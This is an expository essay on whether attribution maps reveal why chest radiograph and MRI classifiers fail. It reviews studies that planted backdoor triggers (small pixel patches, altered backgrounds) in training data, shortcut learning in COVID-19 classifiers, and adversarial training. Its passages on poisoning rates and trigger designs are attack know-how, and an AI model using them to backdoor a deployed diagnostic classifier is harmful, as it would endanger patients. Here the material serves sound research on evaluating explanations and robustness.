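Suppose restyling a radiograph makes a classifier miss a pneumonia, and the highlight on its attribution map moves from the lower left lung to the right shoulder. It is tempting to conclude that the classifier has a weakness at the shoulder. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The map shows what the classifier uses.
2. A shift in the map shows a shift in what the classifier uses.
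3. The region that gained or lost weight in the map caused the error.
4. The weakness recurs in other radiographs and other classifiers.

Each premise needs its own evidence, because one can fail even if all those before it hold. The first premise is hard to test on an ordinary classifier because nobody knows what the classifier uses. In *Leveraging Expert Input for Robust and Explainable AI-Assisted Lung Cancer Detection* (2024), maps from different methods barely overlapped with each other or with the marked disease, although the classifier performed well. Either the classifier relied on something other than the lesions or the maps were wrong, and we can't tell which from the overlap alone.

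### Planting the cause

One way around this is to build a classifier whose evidence is known. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images and labels them with a chosen finding. The trained classifier behaves normally on clean images but predicts that finding whenever the trigger appears. An experimenter who plants the trigger knows which pixels cause the error and can check whether the attribution map highlights them.

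In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) trained a DenseNet-121 on ChestX-ray14 images after adding a 3 × 3-pixel black square to the centre of 40% of them. On test images with this trigger, the network predicted the planted labels with an AUROC of 1.00. On clean images its AUROC was 0.85, about the same as that of a network trained without the trigger, so an ordinary test would not have exposed the backdoor. At the best point in training, even a single black pixel worked as a trigger.

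They then computed Grad-CAM maps for one radiograph with and without the trigger square. The highlight lay over the middle of the lungs in the clean image, and adding the square moved it towards the breastbone, where the square was. A map from a middle layer of the network located the square more precisely. The two images differ in only nine pixels, and nothing else can have moved the map, so this is good evidence for the first two premises in this one case.

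This evidence still comes from only one radiograph, and Nwadike and colleagues did not measure how much the highlight overlapped the trigger. The highlight was also already close to the centre of the image, so it did not have to move far to reach it. They also trained networks on triggers at random positions but show no maps for those.

Sun, Shi and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test in *Improving explainable AI with patch perturbation-based evaluation pipeline*. They trained a VGG-16 to classify chest radiographs as normal, COVID-19, lung opacity or viral pneumonia, with triggers in 10% of the training images. The triggers were squares and circles 20 to 60 pixels wide, on images 299 pixels wide. Every trigger worked on more than 95% of the images, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 94.0% to an average of 93.4%.

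Sun and colleagues scored seven attribution methods in two ways. They measured the overlap between the highlighted area and the trigger (the shared area divided by the total area they cover together). They also replaced the highlighted pixels with those of the unaltered radiograph and counted how often this restored the original answer. Because the two images are identical outside the trigger, this region swap can create a seam only where it cuts through the trigger.

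The table gives the results for square triggers in a corner of the image. LIME switches groups of neighbouring pixels on and off and fits a simple model to the classifier's responses. Ablation also removes or modifies parts of the image. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map.

| | 20-pixel trigger: overlap | 20-pixel trigger: answers restored | 60-pixel trigger: overlap | 60-pixel trigger: answers restored |
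|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.37 | 68% | 0.14 | 20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.53 | 57% | 0.21 | 18% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.05 | 56% | 0.13 | 13% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.14 | 31% | 0.12 | 12% |
| Occlusion | 0.22 | 42% | 0.54 | 16% |
| Ablation | 0.33 | 96% | 0.44 | 58% |
| LIME | 0.50 | 76% | 0.37 | 24% |

All seven methods did much better than chance. A randomly placed square the size of the smaller trigger would overlap with it by about 0.002 on average. Grad-CAM, the method in Nwadike and colleagues' example, came last for the smaller trigger and second to last for the larger one. Its coarse grid only partly explains this. Replacing the area it highlighted for the 60-pixel trigger restored 13% of the answers, but would have restored nearly all of them if that area had contained the trigger and merely been too large.

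The two scores often disagree. Occlusion overlapped most with the larger trigger, but replacing the area it highlighted restored only 16% of the answers. Ablation overlapped less, but replacing its area restored 58%. Sun and colleagues suggest, for similar cases, that the map missed the part of the trigger that mattered most. It is also possible that any sizeable remnant of the trigger was enough to cause the error. Either way, the first premise can hold while the third fails, because occlusion highlighted the right place but replacing that area left most of the errors in place.

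Two other figures in their results are hard to reconcile. When the trigger was a small circle at a random position, LIME's overlap with it was 0.0007, lower than if LIME had highlighted the entire image, yet replacing the highlighted area restored 81% of the answers. The individual figures therefore deserve some caution, although the broad pattern appears for many triggers.

### From a patch to a whole image

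A trigger can be a patch or a style change. Bajcsy, Cardone and colleagues (2025) give an example of each that someone could use in practice, a sticky note and an Instagram filter. There are several reasons to expect attribution maps to do worse on the filter.

The first is dilution. Suppose a 9-pixel trigger raises the raw score by 5. Each pixel then contributes 0.56 on average, which stands out on any map. If a style change raises the score by the same amount through all 50,176 pixels of a 224-pixel image, each contributes an average of 0.0001, which may be far less than the map's ordinary variation from pixel to pixel.

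If a style change alters every pixel, there is also no correct answer to compare the map with. A map that highlights a tenth of the image has an overlap of 0.1 with the altered area wherever the highlight falls, so the overlap score is useless. The experimenter would have to know already which changes mattered, which is what the map was supposed to show.

The backdoored network has learned to predict one finding whenever a small pattern is present, whatever else is in the image. A style attack, by contrast, works on a classifier that nobody has tampered with, probably by slightly changing many weak features at once. It is also harder to repair than a patch, which can be replaced to recover the original radiograph, because restoring the style of one region leaves an image in two styles.

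Some direct evidence comes from brain scans. In *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks*, Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars (2026) used the black background of MRI slices as a trigger by changing every pixel value of 0 to 1, a difference too small to see. They added this trigger to tumour-free slices and labelled them as tumours. These slices made up 10% of the data. The trigger worked on all 150 test slices that contained it.

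In the paper's example, a plain gradient map highlighted the altered background, but Guided Grad-CAM and the gradient multiplied by the pixel value highlighted other parts of the image. The multiplication probably explains the second failure, since the background's value of 1 is tiny compared with the values of brain tissue. The classifier was using the background, so someone who had computed only those two maps would have looked for the cause in the wrong place.

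The gradient map also partly highlighted the background of a slice with a real tumour and no trigger. Nikulins and colleagues take this as a sign that the network was checking for the trigger. If they are right, an auditor could find a backdoor without having the trigger. But their interpretation needs a comparison with the maps of a network trained on clean data, because that network may respond to the background too.

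The same approach would work for style. One could restyle only the left lung in a tenth of the training radiographs, label those "pneumonia", and train a classifier on the mixture. If restyling the left lung then made the classifier predict pneumonia and restyling the right lung did not, one would know that the left lung was the responsible region. Applying the style to the entire image would then show whether an attribution map still highlights the left lung when the rest of the image has changed too.

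### A region can gain weight without doing anything

The second premise has a problem whichever method is used, because a classifier's weights stay the same when the image changes. The claim that it "uses the shoulder more" after restyling can only mean that the shoulder contributes more to the score in this image, or that the score has become more sensitive to the shoulder. For example, if a linear classifier multiplies a pixel by 0.01, brightening the pixel from 100 to 150 raises its contribution from 1 to 1.5, even though the weight is still 0.01.

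Most maps also show relative values, which can mislead about the third premise. Suppose the lung contributes 3 points to the pneumonia score and the shoulder 1, so their shares are 75% and 25%. Restyling destroys most of the evidence in the lung, reducing its contribution to 1, while the shoulder's contribution stays the same. Each share is now 50%, so the highlight spreads to the shoulder even though the entire 2-point loss happened in the lung.

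The premise is also too easy to satisfy, because a region can meet it by either gaining or losing weight, and almost any shift produces regions of both kinds. An investigator who expects a shortcut will point to the shoulder, one who expects lost evidence will point to the lung, and the same pair of maps will seem to support both. Prediction-saliency correlation measures whether maps and predictions change together, so it cannot identify which region changed the prediction. Identifying that region requires intervening on it directly.

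### Shortcuts in COVID-19 classifiers

The best example of combining maps with interventions is DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, a preprint whose journal version appeared in 2021. Early in the pandemic, many teams trained classifiers on radiographs of COVID-19 patients from one source and radiographs of healthy people or patients with other diseases from another. A classifier could then predict COVID-19 from any difference between the sources, including how the images looked, rather than from signs of the disease.

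DeGrave and colleagues recreated this situation. They trained a DenseNet-121 on a collection that combined 408 COVID-19 radiographs from publications and websites with all of ChestX-ray14. They also built a second collection from hospitals in one region of Spain. The classifiers' AUROC was above 0.99 on new images from the collection used for training, but between 0.70 and 0.76 on the other collection, so they lost about half of their advantage over guessing.

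That gap suggested a shortcut but did not identify it. The network might instead have been too complex, or the datasets might have differed in what counted as COVID-19. But simpler networks did no better, and the gap persisted when DeGrave and colleagues labelled the Spanish radiographs positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

DeGrave and colleagues made their attribution maps using expected gradients, with COVID-negative images as baselines. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, the corners of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. The researchers then ran further tests, each of which provided information that the maps could not.

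One study used CycleGAN to turn COVID-negative radiographs into images that resembled the positive ones, and the reverse. CycleGAN changed the opacity of the lungs, as real disease would, but it also added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the generated images to the new class, so these changes together were enough to reverse the prediction. The result does not show which change was responsible, because the generator learns whatever separates the two image sources, including features the classifier may ignore.

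To separate the features, they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative radiograph and measured the raw score:

| Change | Raw score before | Raw score after |
|---|---|---|
| Positive image given the negative image's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 |
| Negative image given the positive image's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 |
| Shoulders of a negative image moved to the top corners | −11.24 | −4.77 |

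In the second row, a letter raised the predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. The p-values imply that no random patch lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and that only four raised the negative image's score more. This is much stronger evidence than a highlight because it shows that the marker affects the score and that an arbitrary patch usually affects it less.

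However, none of the three changes reverses the classification at a threshold of 0.5. The positive image still has a probability of 0.99, and the negative image stays just below the threshold. Each marker strongly influences the output, but showing that it causes an error would take a further test, such as swapping the marker and the shoulders together. The swaps also did not test the brightness of the image borders, which is the closest of these features to a style.

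The last experiment showed that testing at an outside hospital is not a sufficient check either. Networks trained to recognise the patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam kept an AUROC of at least 0.94 on the other collection. A COVID-19 classifier that relied on such a feature could do well at a new hospital if the feature was also associated with the disease there. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their classifiers' performance came from signs of the disease.

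### A defence of maps

A defender of attribution maps can fairly answer that a map only has to suggest where to look, not prove anything. A radiograph divided into a 7 × 7 grid has 49 squares and 1,176 pairs of squares, and an error may occur only when two regions change together. A map narrows these to a few candidates, and testing a wrong one takes only a few runs of the classifier. In DeGrave and colleagues' study, maps highlighted the markers and the shoulders, and interventions confirmed both. Sun and colleagues' results also support using maps this way, since even the weakest methods located small triggers far better than chance.

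The defence holds for regions that a map highlights, but not for those it leaves blank, as the MRI background shows. This matters because people tend to follow up a highlight only when it looks wrong, as it does on a letter. They may not test a highlight on a hazy lung because it looks medically reasonable, yet in a restyled radiograph the lung may be where the altered texture misled the classifier. It is therefore worth swapping a random selection of low-ranked regions as well, which also provides the control.

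### Clearer maps from hardened classifiers

If maps are good for finding candidates, classifiers that produce clear maps might be preferable. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) obtained such maps by training a ResNet-50 on CheXpert radiographs altered by a PGD attack, so that the network learned to resist such attacks. Six radiologists then rated gradient maps of 100 radiographs from 0 (no relation to the disease) to 5 (a clear and unambiguous relation).

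Maps from the ordinary network scored 0.57 on average, and those from the adversarially trained network 2.20. A third network used separate normalisation settings for clean and attacked images, which raised the score to 2.69 and kept accuracy close to the ordinary network's. Adding random noise to the training images was less effective. A radiologist gave maps from two such networks 1.14 and 1.35, against 2.14 for adversarial training. The improvement from adversarial training is large, but even the best network's maps averaged below 3, the score for a "definite partial correlation".

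The mathematics explains much of the improvement. If an attack may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, the worst it can do to the error $J$ is roughly

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon} J(x+\delta) \approx J(x) + \epsilon\sum_i \left|\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Training on attacked images therefore penalises the sum of the gradients' sizes. Large gradients remain only where they help the network enough to outweigh the penalty, so the speckle of an ordinary gradient map fades. The clearer map correctly shows that the network has become less sensitive to tiny changes in most pixels.

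Whether a hardened network is safer depends on the threat, because it can resist small pixel attacks and still be sensitive to style. Han and colleagues trained against attacks that change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$ = 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, or little more than one grey level out of 255. Suppose a hardened network's raw score has a gradient of 0.001 at each of 10,000 lung pixels and zero everywhere else, so its map shows the lungs clearly. An attack within the limit can change the score by only 0.05. But brightening the lungs by 0.1, which a different exposure might do, changes it by about 1 point if the gradient stays the same.

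Two findings suggest that this concern applies in practice. In Xu and colleagues' experiment on photographs, training on PGD images gave little protection against the style attack. And when Han and colleagues tested their classifiers on 22,433 radiographs from another institution, the hardened network with the best maps did slightly worse than the ordinary one on an enlarged heart, edema and atelectasis. They list a shift in pixel intensities between the two collections and robust training's need for more data as contributing factors. The collections also differ in their patients and labels. Still, the network with the clearer maps was no more resistant to a change in the look of the images.

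The radiologists' ratings also measure plausibility, and Han and colleagues leave open whether such maps make diagnoses more accurate. The separate settings are hard to use in practice because a hospital does not know in advance whether a radiograph has been altered, and so does not know which settings to use.

### Will the weakness recur?

A vulnerability is a weakness that the same kind of alteration can exploit repeatedly, rather than a single error. The fourth premise concerns how widely that weakness can be exploited, and research on ordinary attacks gives reason for caution about it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 16 peer-reviewed papers on attacks against chest classifiers. All 16 used a single collection of radiographs, nine tested a single network design, and nine tested only yes-or-no classification.

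Their evaluation covered three datasets, seven models and 18 diseases, and varied the size and number of steps of the PGD attack. They report that how robust a model appeared depended considerably on the dataset, the model design and the measure used, and that some models resisted the attacks. This contradicts the impression from earlier papers that white-box attacks on chest classifiers nearly always succeed.

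The measure matters because a patient can have several diseases. Ghamizi and colleagues propose comparing the $k$ most probable findings before thresholds come into play:

$$\mathrm{acc}_k = \frac{|\,\text{top } k \text{ true findings} \,\cap\, \text{top } k \text{ predicted findings}\,|}{k}$$

Suppose a patient has an effusion and atelectasis, and after an attack the classifier ranks effusion first and a mass second. If effusion is the leading true finding, the score at $k = 1$ is 1, and the attack appears to have failed. At $k = 2$ the score is 0.5. Arguably, an error should also count for less if the two diseases need the same treatment. A weakness in one region of the image could likewise appear or vanish depending on which errors we count.

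If a whole model's robustness varies this much, a claim about one region of the chest needs at least as much testing. Repeating the test with different network designs and different training data can help show where a weakness comes from. If restyling the shoulder causes errors in five networks of different designs trained on the same radiographs, but not in networks trained on other radiographs, the weakness probably comes from the training data, and changing the design will not help. The reliance on side markers in DeGrave and colleagues' study was a weakness of this kind.

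Confirming that the shoulder matters also requires new radiographs, not the ones that suggested it, because searching many regions produces false leads. If one tests 20 harmless regions and each has a 5% chance of appearing to matter, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

### What one may claim

The evidence in the shoulder example could reach any of four levels. The table gives the most that each would justify, with invented numbers.

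| Evidence | Justified claim |
|---|---|
| A map of the restyled radiograph | By this method, the shoulder has the highest attribution for the pneumonia score in this image. |
| A shift larger than in the controls | When this style change causes a missed pneumonia, attribution tends to move towards the shoulder. |
| A swap of the region | Restyling the shoulder accounts for 1.2 of the 3 points by which the score fell in this image, and restoring it brings the finding back. |
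| Replication | In classifiers trained on these data, restoring the shoulder corrects 30 of 40 missed pneumonias, while restoring a random region of the same size corrects 4. |

An attribution map that highlights the shoulder is a reason to test that region, but it isn't enough to call the region a vulnerability. A controlled style shift can show that the highlight is associated with the error, but this association could also arise because lost evidence elsewhere has raised the shoulder's share of the attribution. Pasting the shifted style into the shoulder alone is the first test that can provide sufficient evidence of cause for that image and classifier, provided that a harmless style pasted into the same place does not have the same effect.

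A general statement requires replication, and it should name the style, finding, training data and network designs tested. A radiologist also has to confirm that the pneumonia is still visible in the restyled images, because the classifier is right to stop reporting pneumonia that is no longer visible. No map or swap can replace this check, which Pal and colleagues asked a clinician to do for their images.
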